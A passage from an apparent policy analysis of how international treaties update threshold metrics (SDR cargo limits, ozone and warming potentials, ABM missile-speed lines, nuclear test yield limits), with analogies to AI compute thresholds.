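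In May 1999 governments adopted a new treaty, the Montreal Convention, to replace the Warsaw system among the countries that join it. It took effect in November 2003. The cargo limit was again 17 SDR per kilogram, but Article 24 added a procedure for raising it. Every five years the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, calculates how far consumer prices have risen since the last revision in the countries whose currencies make up the SDR. It uses a weighted average of their national price indices. If prices have risen by more than 10 per cent, ICAO notifies the parties of new limits, which take effect six months later. A majority of the parties can block the revision by registering disapproval within three months, and the matter then goes to a meeting of the parties.

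| Date of effect | Inflation since the last revision | Cargo limit per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Not applicable | 17 SDR |
| December 2009 | 13.1 per cent | 19 SDR |
| December 2019 | 13.9 per cent | 22 SDR |
| December 2024 | 17.9 per cent | 26 SDR |

The 2014 review led to no change because inflation had been too low. If prices rise by more than 30 per cent, a third of the parties can ask for an earlier revision.

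This is an adjustment in that governments agree to it when they join. The US Senate, which took more than twenty years to approve the SDR, did not have to vote on any of the later increases. The treaty has about 140 parties, so more than 70 governments would have to object to stop an increase, and a government that does nothing counts as accepting it. A party whose objection fails has to accept the new limit or leave the treaty.

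The reviews preserve the limit's value in 2003, not its value in 1974 or 1929. In December 2024, 26 SDR were worth about $34. Adjusted for American consumer prices since 1974, the old limit of $20 per kilogram would have been about $130, and 14.74 grams of gold cost more than $1,200. Anyone who wants to restore "the original limit" therefore has to specify a year and a measure of value.

Article 24 works because governments already publish price indices that the parties trust. An AI treaty could copy the procedure to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, but it would need an agreed index of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every 5 to 14 months, which is too wide a range to serve as that index.

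Article 24 also does not allow ICAO to replace the SDR with another metric, so a replacement would require an amendment. But Article 23 of the Montreal Convention refers to the SDR "as defined by the International Monetary Fund", so the IMF can change what the SDR contains without one. When it added the Chinese renminbi in October 2016, the renminbi's exchange rate began to affect what airlines owed for lost cargo, and Chinese inflation began to count in the reviews. The parties to the Convention had never voted on either change. Winter had refused to let an outside body control the metric without the Senate's approval. By 2003 the Senate had given that approval, as had the other member countries' legislatures.

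## Ozone and climate treaties and the weights given to different gases

Two environmental treaties, like the SDR, combine unlike things into one total. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gases. Under both, a government multiplies its tonnes of each gas by a weight that reflects the harm a tonne does, and must keep the total below a limit. The weights come from scientific estimates, which researchers revise, so the negotiators had to decide whether a revision would affect commitments already made. The Montreal Protocol lets the parties change the weights for everyone, by majority vote if necessary, while the Kyoto Protocol allowed new weights only for commitments made after the revision.

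### Ozone-depleting potential

A gas's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) is the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys divided by the amount a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. CFC-11 is one of the chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Its ODP is 1 by definition, and the Montreal Protocol lists 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115. A country that uses 100 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-115 has a "calculated level" of 100 × 1 + 100 × 0.6 = 160 tonnes. Because the limit applies to the whole group of gases, the country's companies could replace the CFC-11 with 125 tonnes of CFC-113 and leave the total unchanged.

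For some gases the estimates are uncertain, and the Protocol gives a range, such as 0.02 to 0.06. Governments must use the highest value in the range.

### How the parties change the weights

Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust the ODPs and the timetable for cutting each group of gases, based on regular scientific assessments. Under the 1987 version, reproduced in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 2*, the parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting and make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

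In 1987 that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the gases, so the largest users could together block a change. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, also published by UNEP, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties.

The parties have used their power to change the weights at least once. On 7 December 1995 they lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a pesticide farmers used for fumigating soil, from 0.7 to 0.6, effective 1 January 1997. The United Nations' official notice, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), shows why this was uncontroversial. Methyl bromide is the only gas in its group, and its limits are percentages of each country's own 1991 level, so the new weight did not change how many tonnes a country was allowed. For example,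 a developed country that used 1,000 tonnes in 1991 had to come down to 75 per cent of that by 2001. Its limit was 525 weighted tonnes at the old weight and 450 at the new one, but both equal 750 tonnes of methyl bromide.

A weight matters more when a limit combines several gases. HCFCs are refrigerants that do less damage than CFCs and partly replaced them. From 1996, each developed country's cap on HCFCs was its 1989 HCFC level plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC level, both weighted by ozone-depletion potential (ODP). A country that used 10,000 tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 1989 would have had a cap of 280 + 110 = 390 weighted tonnes. At HCFC-22's ODP of 0.055, that allowed about 7,090 tonnes of the gas. Later scientific assessments put its ODP at about 0.04, which would have lowered the cap to 280 + 80 = 360 weighted tonnes but allowed 9,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. The parties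 kept 0.055, which made the limit stricter than the updated weight would have.

The weights also stop mattering once a limit reaches zero, because zero tonnes multiplied by any weight is still zero. Since the Montreal Protocol phases out most ozone-depleting gases almost completely, an error in their weights mattered only temporarily.

### One adjustment and one amendment

The parties have changed the timetable far more often than the weights. At a meeting in Montreal in September 2007, they agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner. The 1995 timetable required developing countries to stop increasing their use of HCFCs from 2016 and end it by 2040. UNEP's *Annex III* (2007) moved those dates to 2013 and 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment. The change became binding on every party on 14 May 2008 without ratification.

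The hurry had to do with weights in the other treaty. HCFC production had risen in developing countries, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD 2008) links the rise to perverse incentives under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. Kyoto's weight for HFC-23 was 11,700, so a factory that destroyed one tonne could earn credits for 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some factories therefore had a reason to make more HCFC-22 than their customers needed.

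Adding a new gas to the Protocol requires an amendment. Article 2(10) of the 1987 text provides for a two-thirds vote, but it also refers to the amendment procedure in the parent 1985 ozone convention, which requires governments to ratify.

The parties used this slower route to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older refrigerants. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone but warm the climate strongly. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, and it took effect on 1 January 2019, according to the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024). It binds only governments that ratify it. The United States did so in 2022, after the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27.

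ODPs were useless for controlling HFCs, whose ODPs would have been close to zero. The Kigali Amendment introduced a second set of weights, global warming potentials (GWPs), which compare each gas's warming effect with that of carbon dioxide. UNEP's *Annex I*, which contains the amendment, lists a GWP of 1,430 for HFC-134a, a gas used in car air conditioning, and 675 for HFC-32. Most developed countries must cut their GWP-weighted total to 15 per cent of the baseline by 2036, and most developing countries to 20 per cent by 2045. Because these limits never reach zero, the weights will still affect compliance after the final cuts.

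The amendment also added GWPs to what the parties may adjust under Article 2(9). Governments therefore had to ratify the new metric, but a majority can now change its values. The power covers "the global warming potentials specified" in the annexes, where the column is headed "100-Year Global Warming Potential". A majority could replace 1,430 with a better estimate, but switching to a different measure of climate harm would probably need another amendment. This division between updating values and changing the metric is clearer than the one in Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act.

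Some HCFCs have no GWP in the annexes, and their GWP counts as 0 until the parties add a value by adjustment. This default is lenient, unlike the strict treatment of uncertain ODPs.

### Global warming potential and the Kyoto Protocol

To calculate a GWP, scientists estimate how much heat a tonne of gas traps over a chosen period, usually 100 years, and divide it by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. In UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, the UN climate secretariat compares such weights to "exchange rates". The formula is the same as for ozone:

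Total in carbon dioxide equivalent = sum of (GWP of each gas × tonnes of that gas)

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, publishes new global warming potentials (GWPs) in its main reports. The values change because scientists learn more about the gases and because the atmosphere changes.

Developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77 and China, at first opposed using GWPs at all because of the scientific uncertainty. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), a history written for the climate secretariat, also describes a dispute about timing. The United States proposed that the parties choose the methods for measuring emissions at their first meeting under the new treaty. Some governments worried that they would then adopt the treaty without knowing how much they had promised. The Kyoto conference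 in December 1997 therefore settled the matter itself and adopted the GWPs in the IPCC's 1995 report.

Revisions were the hardest part to negotiate because governments wanted certainty about their targets but also wanted to use better science when it arrived. The United States and the EU worked out a compromise, which became the last sentence of Article 5(3). The parties can review and revise the GWPs, but a revision applies only to commitments for periods adopted after it.

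According to Depledge, New Zealand insisted on the word "adopted", and the EU objected before giving way. The word matters if governments agree on targets for a future period and then revise the weights before that period begins. Without it, the new weights could apply to targets that governments had negotiated using the old weights.

The negotiators applied the same principle to the methods for estimating emissions and to the EU's membership. Ten countries joined the EU in 2004, but its joint target of an 8 per cent cut still covered only the fifteen earlier members.

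| Rules | Source of the GWPs | Weight for methane |
|---|---|---|
| First Kyoto period, 2008–2012 | IPCC's second report, 1995 | 21 |
| Second Kyoto period, 2013–2020 | IPCC's fourth report, 2007 | 25 |
| Reporting under the Paris Agreement | IPCC's fifth report, 2013 | 28 |

The Paris reporting rules leave out the higher value of 30 that the IPCC's fifth assessment report gives for methane from fossil fuels. When fossil methane breaks down, it forms carbon dioxide from carbon that had been underground, while the carbon in methane from cattle came out of the air recently. The parties gave up some accuracy for simplicity by using one value for both.

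### How a new weight can turn compliance into a breach

Suppose a state emits 100 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide and 2 Mt of methane in the base year and promises to cut its total by 10 per cent. Some years later it emits 80 Mt of carbon dioxide and 2.25 Mt of methane. The table applies each of the three weights to both years, so the baseline also changes with the weight.

| Weight for methane | Baseline | Limit (90 per cent) | Later emissions | Result |
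|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 142 | 127.8 | 127.25 | Complies |
| 25 | 150 | 135 | 136.25 | Fails |
| 28 | 156 | 140.4 | 143 | Fails |

The state cut its carbon dioxide by 20 per cent but let its methane rise by 12.5 per cent. The higher the weight given to methane, the more of the cut this rise cancels. With a weight of *w*, the state complies if 80 + 2.25*w* is no more than 0.9 × (100 + 2*w*), which is true only when *w* is 22.2 or less.

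The revision can also help a state meet its limit. If another state starts from the same baseline and later emits 97 Mt of carbon dioxide and 1.5 Mt of methane, its total is 128.5 with methane weighted at 21, just over the limit of 127.8. At a weight of 25, its total is 134.5, which is within the limit of 135. A state that cut both gases by the same percentage would be unaffected. Recalculating the baseline therefore keeps the commitment constant only for states whose mix of gases stays the same, much as a tariff conversion keeps a duty constant only at one price.

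Under Article 5(3), the first state would comply because the weight of 21 would apply throughout the period. Under a rule like Article 2(9), the parties could switch to 25 partway through, and the state could be in breach without having emitted an extra tonne. Article 2(9) lets the Montreal parties choose when a change takes effect, so they can avoid this by postponing the change, but they are not required to.

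### Objections to majority adjustment

The main objection is that a government can lose the vote and still have to follow the new rule. It agreed to the procedure when it joined, but it couldn't know which weights or dates the others would later choose. A company that has just built a factory to suit the old timetable may have even less warning. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so no government has had to accept one after losing a vote. This was possible partly because industry found substitutes for most of the gases, and developing countries got extra time and money to adopt them. Consensus may well be harder to reach on a weight that decides which country's companies have to stop selling a product.

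Governments also have to give adjustments effect in domestic law. The US Congress prepared for this in the Clean Air Act, which defines the Montreal Protocol as including later adjustments and requires American ODPs to be consistent with the Protocol's. Congress made no such provision for the parties' yearly decisions on how much methyl bromide farmers could still use. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce those decisions as law, partly because governments meeting abroad would otherwise be making American law without Congress. The case raised the same problem of consent in advance, although it did not concern an adjustment.

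### Objections to prospective effect

Applying revised weights only to future commitments protects governments from surprises, but it also keeps old science in use. The IPCC raised its estimate of methane's weight to 23 in 2001 and 25 in 2007, before the first Kyoto period began, yet governments counted methane at 21 until the end of 2012. By the 2007 estimate, this undercounted each tonne of methane by 16 per cent. Governments that set policy by the official weights therefore had too little reason to repair gas pipes or change how farmers managed manure.

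The rule also depends on a next round. The parties agreed in 2011 to use the 2007 values for the second Kyoto period, and adopted targets for it in December 2012. The targets were set by an amendment that needed 144 ratifications and took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period. The parties had also asked their scientific advisory body to examine whether GWPs were the right metric for a third period. In 2016, according to UNFCCC, that body postponed the work until the parties began to consider such a period, which they never did. An AI threshold usually has no end date, so a similar clause would have no effect unless the commitment also expired. Parties to an AI agreement could instead judge each model by the metric in force when its training began.

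Several weights can also be in use at once. From 2015, developed countries reported their emissions to the UN with methane at 25, while developing countries could still use 21. The Paris rules of 2018 added 28. A million tonnes of methane could therefore appear in official reports as 21, 25 or 28 Mt of carbon dioxide equivalent, depending on the country and the treaty. At the climate conference in November 2022, the parties decided that everyone should use the values from the fifth report by the end of 2024. An earlier UNFCCC draft still had that date in square brackets, which negotiators use for disputed wording.

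The weights still differ between treaties. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide under the Kigali Amendment, which uses values from the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, and as 1,300 tonnes under the Paris reporting rules.

Prospective effect is the fairer solution when a government has promised a total for a fixed period and much of what counts toward that total has already happened. Adjustment is better suited to an open-ended commitment, provided the parties give enough notice. The Montreal notice periods normally add up to at least a year, which is enough time to update calculations but short for replacing equipment.

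### Disputes over the choice of climate metric

So far the parties have disagreed about when to update GWPs. Some scientists and governments object to using GWPs at all, or at least to using them over 100 years. A draft decision (UNFCCC 2011) states that GWP "was not designed with a particular policy goal in mind", that it has limitations for short-lived gases, and that other metrics may be preferable for some goals.

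Methane causes most of the difficulty because it stays in the air for only about twelve years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Methane's GWP in the fifth report is 84 when calculated over 20 years instead of 100 years. Another measure, the global temperature change potential (GTP), compares how much a tonne of each gas raises the temperature in a single future year. Most of the methane has gone after 100 years, so its 100-year GTP is only 4.

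These choices make far more difference than the updates that raised methane's weight from 21 to 28. In the example, the state's total falls by 17.6 per cent, from 108 to 89 Mt, if methane has a weight of 4. With a weight of 84, it rises slightly, from 268 to 269 Mt. Both weights come from the same IPCC report, but the state easily beats its target with the first and makes no progress with the second. People who worry about warming in the next few decades tend to prefer a 20-year horizon, and those who care most about the temperature in 2100 have some reason to prefer the GTP.

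Governments also have an interest in which metric is used. Brazil, which has a very large cattle herd, has argued for the GTP and included figures based on it in the climate target it submitted in 2015. Other governments could reasonably notice that the GTP would make Brazil's methane emissions look much smaller, although that doesn't make Brazil's argument wrong.

Myles Allen and colleagues at Oxford proposed GWP*, a method that weighs methane by whether emissions are rising or falling. Steady methane emissions add little further warming each year, because old methane breaks down about as fast as new methane arrives, whereas steady carbon dioxide emissions keep adding warming. One common version multiplies this year's methane by about 128 and subtracts about 120 times the methane of twenty years ago. A country that cut its methane from 2 to 1.8 Mt over those twenty years gets 230.4 − 240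 = −9.6 Mt of carbon dioxide equivalent, as if it were removing carbon dioxide from the air. One that raised its methane from 0.1 to 0.3 Mt gets 38.4 − 12 = 26.4 Mt.

The second country emits a sixth as much methane as the first. The climate scientists Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner objected in 2019 that using GWP* for individual countries would be unfair because it rewards those, like the first, that already emitted a lot. Supporters of GWP* can answer that it describes the effect on temperature more accurately. Both are right, because a metric that predicts warming well can still share out duties unfairly.

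A government can avoid using an exchange rate between gases by setting a separate limit for each gas. New Zealand did this in a 2019 law that gives methane from farming and waste its own target. With separate limits, revising a GWP cannot put a compliant government in breach. But the government can no longer make up for a missed methane target with a larger cut in carbon dioxide, even if that would be cheaper.

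The UN parties have kept the 100-year GWP as the common metric. Under the 2022 decision, a government may also report totals based on another metric, such as the GTP, but only as supplementary information, and it must state the metric values it used and the IPCC report they come from. The parties must consider by 2028 whether to update the values.

Replacing global warming potentials (GWPs) with another metric would probably have required an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, because Article 5(3) names them. In the Paris Agreement, GWPs appear only in rules that the parties adopted later, so the parties could replace them by another decision, without ratification. But the parties make such decisions by consensus, and governments that would do worse under a new metric can refuse to join the consensus.

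## Arms control limits on missile speed and explosive yield

The ozone and climate treaties stated their limits in numbers from the start. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union included bans on certain capabilities without giving a number, and 25 years later the parties tried to add some. They were moving from a capability to measurable proxies, the reverse of the proposal to replace training compute with a capability score. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by the same two governments in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to an explosive yield of 150 kilotons. Neither government could measure the other's yields directly, so they argued for years about how to estimate them.

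### A ban on capabilities

The ABM Treaty let each side defend two sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty was meant to stop either country from defending its whole territory against long-range ("strategic") nuclear missiles, because the other would probably respond by building more missiles. It did not limit defences against aircraft or shorter-range missiles, so a government might have built a defence against strategic missiles and presented it as one of these. To prevent this, Article VI, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, forbade the parties to give other systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or to test them "in an ABM mode".

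The treaty defined neither "strategic ballistic missiles" nor "in an ABM mode". The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, last updated in April 2000, explains that the two governments took "strategic" missiles to be those covered by a companion agreement on offensive weapons. That agreement covered land-based missiles with a range of at least 5,500 kilometres. But submarines can fire from near the enemy's coast, and the agreement also covered a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. In 1978 the governments agreed on a definition of testing "in an ABM mode" and kept most of it secret.

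By the 1990s, 1,400 kilometres was a poor dividing line between regional and strategic missiles. Both countries had retired their older submarine missiles, while China had a regional missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometres. Iraq's missile attacks on Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991 had also increased American interest in theatre missile defence, which protects troops and allies against regional missiles. If every missile with a range above 1,400 kilometres counted as strategic, the ABM Treaty would restrict the more advanced theatre defences, even if those defences were of little use against modern strategic missiles.

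### The 1997 numbers

The United States opened talks with Russia in late 1993. It proposed that an interceptor count as an ABM weapon only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. The CSS-2 reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7.

Russia wanted the treaty to cover more American systems, so it proposed a target speed of 3 kilometres per second and the same limit on the interceptor's speed. It also objected to the word "demonstrated", because an American system might be able to stop Russian missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. A capability threshold for AI has the same weakness if developers choose which tests to run.

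Russia's speed limit would have allowed the US Army's main project, THAAD, whose interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, but ruled out two Navy designs with speeds between 4 and 4.8 kilometres per second. The governments eventually kept the figure of 3 kilometres per second but used it to divide theatre defences into two groups with different rules. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin settled the main points in March 1997, and the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the agreements on 26 September.

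The *First Agreed Statement* (1997) of the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's oversight body, covers the slower systems. These systems "shall be deemed" to comply with Article VI if, in tests, the interceptor never exceeds 3 kilometres per second, the target never exceeds 5 kilometres per second, and the target's range is no more than 3,500 kilometres. The second statement, also published by FAS (1997), applies the same target limits to faster interceptors and bans space-based interceptors. It does not automatically treat the faster systems as compliant. According to an American fact sheet published by FAS, they still had to comply with Article VI in other respects.

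| System | Interceptor speed | Result if all test targets stay within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD | About 2.8 km/s | Complies automatically |
| Navy Theater Wide | Just under 4.5 km/s | The United States judges whether it complies with Article VI |
| Any space-based interceptor | Treated as above 3 km/s | Banned |

The new numbers therefore replaced the capability test only for the slower systems, and the faster ones remained subject to it. Under the first statement, a slow system that met the three conditions complied whatever else it could do, so Russia could not have contested its compliance by showing that it could stop strategic missiles. The EU's presumption works the other way round, because it covers models above 10^25 FLOP instead of exempting those below, and providers can contest it.

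### Whether the numbers preserved the ban

American officials argued that the numbers clarified the treaty without weakening it. Some arms control analysts disagreed. According to the Congressional Research Service, they pointed out that an interceptor that works against a target moving at 5 kilometres per second does not suddenly become useless at 7. If a radar detects a warhead 350 kilometres away, the defenders have 70 seconds to respond at the lower speed and 50 at the higher one, which makes interception harder but not necessarily impossible. On this view, the first statement would have exempted some systems that Article VI had banned.

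The analysts also objected to the second statement's preamble, in which the parties promised not to deploy theatre defences that posed a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces. Article VI applied even to a single interceptor that could stop a single strategic missile. Under the new phrase, officials could instead weigh the defences against the other side's whole force. If one side's theatre defences could stop 50 warheads and the other side had 3,000, the defences would have the capability that Article VI banned but would hardly pose a realistic threat. The preamble could therefore weaken the ban even if the speed limits were well chosen.

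Critics on the other side complained that the United States had accepted too much. They expected American officials to make theatre defences less capable than they could be, to avoid long disputes with Russia over compliance. Some also thought the treaty had never applied to theatre defences, so any numerical limit would be a new restriction. The administration replied that Article VI already mentioned systems other than ABM systems. That reply is convincing as a reading of the treaty, but it does not show that 3 and 5 kilometres per second were the right figures.

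### Who had to approve the numbers

When the talks began, the Clinton administration said they were meant to "clarify" the treaty and that the result would not need the Senate's consent. Congress responded with section 232 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1995. Under the section, an agreement that would "substantively modify" the ABM Treaty could not bind the United States unless the president used the constitutional treaty power, which requires the Senate's consent. *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (Warner, 1997) quotes the section, which Warner had introduced as a Republican senator. Congress did not define a substantive change. Its negotiators acknowledged that opinions differed widely and asked the administration to consult the Senate.

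Clinton (1994) maintained in *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* that section 232 could not restrict the ways the Constitution allows Congress to approve such changes. In 1996 the administration conceded that the agreement on slower interceptors would be a substantive change, but then argued that a majority in each house could approve it instead of two-thirds of the Senate. If every member voted, approval would take 51 senators and 218 representatives instead of 67 senators.

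The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1996) supported this position in a formal opinion, reasoning that treaty partners can agree to change their obligations and that Congress can authorise the president to make such an agreement. Its examples included the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons, which Congress had approved by joint resolution. The office also cited a condition that the Senate had attached in 1988 to its approval of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The condition let the president adopt a new interpretation with either the Senate's consent or a statute, which was good evidence against senators who now insisted that only the Senate could approve a change.

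The administration suggested that Congress had already approved the numbers, because the defence act for fiscal 1996 had used a target speed of 5 kilometres per second and a range of 3,500 kilometres to define a test that would bring a theatre defence under the treaty. Opponents answered that these figures were only part of the agreement and that Congress had not seen the rest. They were right, since the act contained neither the dividing line of 3 kilometres per second nor the second statement's ban on space-based interceptors. In March 1997 the administration agreed to submit the agreements on missile speeds to the Senate.

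Two months later the Senate obtained a similar promise about a separate agreement, which named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. It did so by attaching a condition to its approval of changes to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. As the White House (1997) restated it in a certificate to Congress, the condition covered agreements that added parties to the ABM Treaty or changed the territory to which it applied. The condition did not mention missile speeds, but the two speed agreements could take effect only together with the succession agreement, so the Senate could have blocked all three by rejecting that one.

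The president certified that he would comply, but in a separate message the White House (1997) said that the succession agreement made "no substantive change". Warner disagreed, because any of the three additional countries could block future American amendments. Each had a point, since the limits on missile defence stayed the same but the United States would need more governments' consent to change them. A similar dispute could arise if new countries joined an AI treaty that required unanimity to replace its metric.

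Many of the Republicans who demanded a vote wanted to end the ABM Treaty and hoped to use the debate to attack it, but their motives do not make their legal argument wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service, some senators who supported the treaty also wanted a vote, to protect the Senate's constitutional role.

Clinton never submitted the agreements. He had said he would wait until the Russian parliament approved START II, a treaty on reducing strategic nuclear weapons. It did so in April 2000, but on the condition that START II would take effect only if the United States ratified the 1997 agreements. By then the Clinton administration also wanted to change the ABM Treaty to allow a limited national missile defence. Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* explains that Article XV let either side withdraw on six months' notice if the treaty jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George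 W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. The numbers the five governments had accepted never took effect because the American government did not complete its approval procedure.

### Yield or seismic magnitude

Officials had considered limiting nuclear tests by seismic magnitude, which measures the strength of the waves an explosion sends through the ground. In February 1960 the Eisenhower administration proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts estimated to correspond to a yield of about 20 kilotons. The Soviet government accepted the idea with conditions the following month, but the talks did not produce a treaty.

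In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests by yield, the energy that an explosion releases. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that he and the other negotiators had to draft the treaty with a blank space for the size of the limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger raised this to 150 before the Soviets could answer, because the Defense Department would not accept less.

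Foreign seismic stations could easily monitor all three levels, so van der Vink and Paine think the Americans probably chose 150 kilotons because it would interfere least with their weapons programme. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large tests in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could use a remote Arctic island. Negotiators arguing about which warheads they could test had good reason to prefer kilotons, because it would have been harder to judge what they were giving up from a seismic magnitude.

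A yield limit also treats both countries more equally. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's strength, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so an explosion in Nevada has a lower magnitude than one of the same yield in Kazakhstan. Under a magnitude limit, the United States could have tested larger weapons than the Soviet Union, and either government could have gained by moving its tests to more absorbent ground.

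However, a magnitude limit would have been easier to check, because seismologists abroad could measure magnitude with their own instruments but had to convert it to yield to check a yield limit. AI thresholds involve a similar choice, since compute is easier to verify but capability matters more.

### From magnitude to kilotons

Seismologists calculate magnitude from the logarithm of the wave's height, adjusted for its period and for distance. Other things being equal, a wave ten times as high adds one unit. They then estimate the yield from a formula based on explosions of known size:

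Magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield in kilotons) + site correction

The constants A and B come from past tests, and the site correction allows for differences in the ground. The American government kept its values of A and B secret, but outside seismologists often use about 0.75 for B. At that value, doubling the yield adds only 0.23 to the magnitude, so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If the magnitude is wrong by *d* units, the estimated yield is wrong by a factor of 10^(*d*/0.75), which is about 2.5 for an error of 0.3. An explosion of 150 kilotons could then be estimated at 377 kilotons or at 60.

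The site correction can easily be that large. In 1965 the United States exploded 80 kilotons under an Alaskan island in a test called Longshot. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. With a slope of 0.75, that error corresponds to about 0.43 magnitude units. The ground in Kazakhstan also transmits seismic waves well, so without a sufficient correction the United States would overestimate the yields of Soviet tests.

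### Suspected Soviet breaches

In the early 1980s some Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration called several of them "likely" violations. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, treated Soviet violations as fact. Many seismologists thought the American government was not correcting enough for the difference between the test sites.

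In early 1986 the CIA changed its method to make a larger correction. Press reports at the time said this lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 per cent. A test the agency had put at 180 kilotons would now be put at 144, and any earlier estimate between 150 and about 187 kilotons would fall below the 150-kiloton limit. The number of suspected breaches therefore fell, although neither the Soviet tests nor the limit had changed.

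The argument continued after the revision. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, still blamed "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" on a failure to account for the geology. According to van der Vink and Paine, a few Soviet tests appear to exceed the limit even with the best correction, but all are within the scatter expected if the true yields were 150 kilotons or less. If a government tests at exactly 150 kilotons and errors are equally likely in both directions, about half the estimates will be above the limit. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since designers cannot predict a new weapon's yield exactly.

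Scatter of this size does not prove compliance either, because it could hide a test of 170 kilotons. The Reagan administration had a reasonable case for wanting better measurements, but a weaker one on how to get them. The original protocol required each side, once the treaty was ratified, to disclose the yields of two tests at each geologically distinct site, which would have helped the United States calculate the site correction. But the United States had not ratified the treaty, partly because senators doubted that it could measure Soviet yields, so it did not receive the data until 1988.

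Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty because they wanted to keep testing and feared that ratification would lead to demands for a complete ban. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for an environmental group that campaigned for such a ban. President Carter had also left the treaty unratified, but he did so because he wanted a complete ban and thought a limit of 150 kilotons was a distraction. Both governments said they were observing the limit throughout.

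### The 1990 protocol

The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating new verification rules in November 1987. The Americans wanted to use a hydrodynamic method, in which engineers bury a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers calculate the size of the explosion from the wave's speed. This method avoids most of the uncertainty about how seismic waves travel through the Earth, but it requires a government to let foreign engineers work beside its nuclear weapons.

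In 1988 each side measured one explosion at the other's test site, using both the hydrodynamic and seismic methods. The Soviet government also disclosed the yields of five earlier tests. A later analysis published by FAS used these results, among others, to argue that the record contained "absolutely no evidence" that the Soviets would violate the limit.

According to FAS's *TTBT*, the governments agreed in June 1990 on new protocols that replaced the originals. Each side gained the right to use the hydrodynamic method on the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists seismic monitoring for tests above 50 kilotons. Because this threshold was well below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, inspectors had a margin in case an explosion was larger than planned. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered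 into force on 11 December 1990 with its limit unchanged.

By then the limit mattered less than it had in 1974. It had not applied until 1976, and both sides had used the interval to run large tests. The American tests included prototypes with two to seven times the permitted yield. Designers had also become better at predicting a large weapon's performance from smaller tests. Yield was a proxy for progress in weapons design, and measuring it better could not stop it from becoming a less useful one.

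### Changing the limit, the proxy or the measurement

The test ban lets us distinguish changes that look alike when a treaty has only one number. The table compares two changes the governments made with two they could have made.

| Change | Effect on permitted tests | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit from 150 to 75 kilotons | Bans tests between those yields | Both governments, and the US Senate or Congress |
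| Replace the yield limit with a magnitude limit | Allows different yields at different sites | The same |
| Use a larger site correction, as the CIA did in 1986 | None, but fewer tests look like breaches | None outside the American government |
| Measure yield at the test site, as agreed in 1990 | None, but each side must admit the other's experts | Both governments and the US Senate |

The last two rows both concern measurement, but only the 1990 change needed the other side's consent. The CIA could revise its formula alone because the formula was not in the treaty and each government judged the other's compliance for itself. The 1990 protocol needed consent because it gave each government new duties, such as admitting foreign engineers. A change of measurement can therefore need as much consent as a change of limit, even if the limit stays the same.

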